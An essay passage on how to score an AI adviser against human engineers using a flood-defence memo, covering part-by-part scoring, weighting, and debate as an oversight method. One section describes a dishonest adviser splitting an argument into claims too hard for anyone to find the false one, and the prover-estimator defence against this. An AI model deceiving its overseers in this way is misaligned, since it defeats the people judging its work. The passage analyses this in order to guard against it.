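The memo as a whole may have no score, but many statements in it do.

| Part of the memo | How to score it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which homes stand below a given water level | Measure a random sample | Days |
| Whether the wall would withstand a given force | Test a scale model | Months |
| The chance of various river levels each winter | Proper scoring rule | Several years |
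| The cost of construction | Compare with the final bill | Several years |
| How much farmland to give up for each home protected | No agreed score | |

The engineer and the model could compete on the first four, and using many cities would provide enough questions to rule out luck. If the model beat the best engineers every time, it would be superhuman at forecasting river levels or estimating costs. This would be a useful result, and no one would have to judge the memo as a whole to reach it.

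Naming an overall winner requires combining the scores. Suppose the engineer scores 80 on costs and 60 on river levels, and the model scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, the engineer wins by 70 to 67.5. If river levels count double, the model wins by 70 to about 66.7. The city can fix the weights before the contest so that a rule decides the winner. Go's rules are partly arbitrary too, including the points White gets for moving second. But a Go player only wants to win, whereas the city wants a good flood plan, and a high weighted score may not mean that it has one.

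The parts may also depend on each other. Perfect cost estimates don't help if the memo recommends building in the wrong place. Irving and colleagues discuss a training method in which a person splits a question into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. This works only if the person knows how to split the question and combine the answers. They raise the same concern about debates that focus on one piece of evidence, because it isn't clear how to combine the pieces when they can't simply be added up.

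A dishonest adviser can exploit the splitting. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes arguments that break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. The model might defend its wetlands with 30 claims about soil, plants and drainage. An opponent could be sure the conclusion was wrong without knowing which claim to attack.

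Their solution is to let the opponent give a probability for each claim. The model loses if it can't then identify one that is too high or too low. Suppose the plan works only if all 30 claims are true, and the opponent gives each one 97 percent. If the claims are independent, the plan has a 40 percent chance of working, and the opponent has made the case against the plan without finding the flaw.

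The method also rejects some good plans. If the real probabilities were each 99 percent, the chance of success would be 74 percent, but few people could tell 97 percent from 99 for a claim about soil. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest adviser can win therefore holds only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A plan for wetlands with a spare drainage channel might pass, but a plan that needs everything to go right would fail, even if it would have worked.

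### One goal or many

Researchers disagree about how far consequences can replace judges. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training programs through rewards, put great trust in consequences. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, as reported in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they expect future systems to learn from the results of their actions, with rewards that come from the environment "rather than coming from human prejudgement". In a talk that Physics World covered, Silver said that giving AI the knowledge humans already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

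If they are right, consequences could determine who did better at most valuable work, as the score determines who wins at Go. Sutton has also proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the total of a single number collected over time. Such a goal would supply a win condition, because whoever collected more would have done better. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* describes a session in which Sutton discussed the hypothesis with the philosopher Julia Haas.

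Others doubt that all work has such a goal. Fluri and colleagues write that in legal decisions "humans may also simply disagree on the right decision", especially when fairness matters as well as accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions and acknowledges that this design "prevents us from evaluating judge accuracy". More data would not help in such cases, because there is no agreed answer to compare the judge's choice with.

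The flood memo partly supports both sides. Silver and Sutton's view fits its forecasts and cost estimates, which can be checked against the river's behavior and the builders' bills, whatever readers think of them. Their view could also cover the whole plan if the council agreed to add up construction costs and flood damage over 50 years and pick the plan with the lower total. But the council would have to choose what to count, and another council might include lost farmland or effects on the town downstream.

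There can still be a clear winner when the work has several goals. If, in city after city, the model's plans cost less, kept more homes dry and took up less land than the best engineers' plans, they would be better however anyone weighed those goals. The choice between the two memos here is harder because the wetlands cover fields that the wall would leave alone. Even if the wetlands kept more homes dry, someone would have to decide what those fields are worth.
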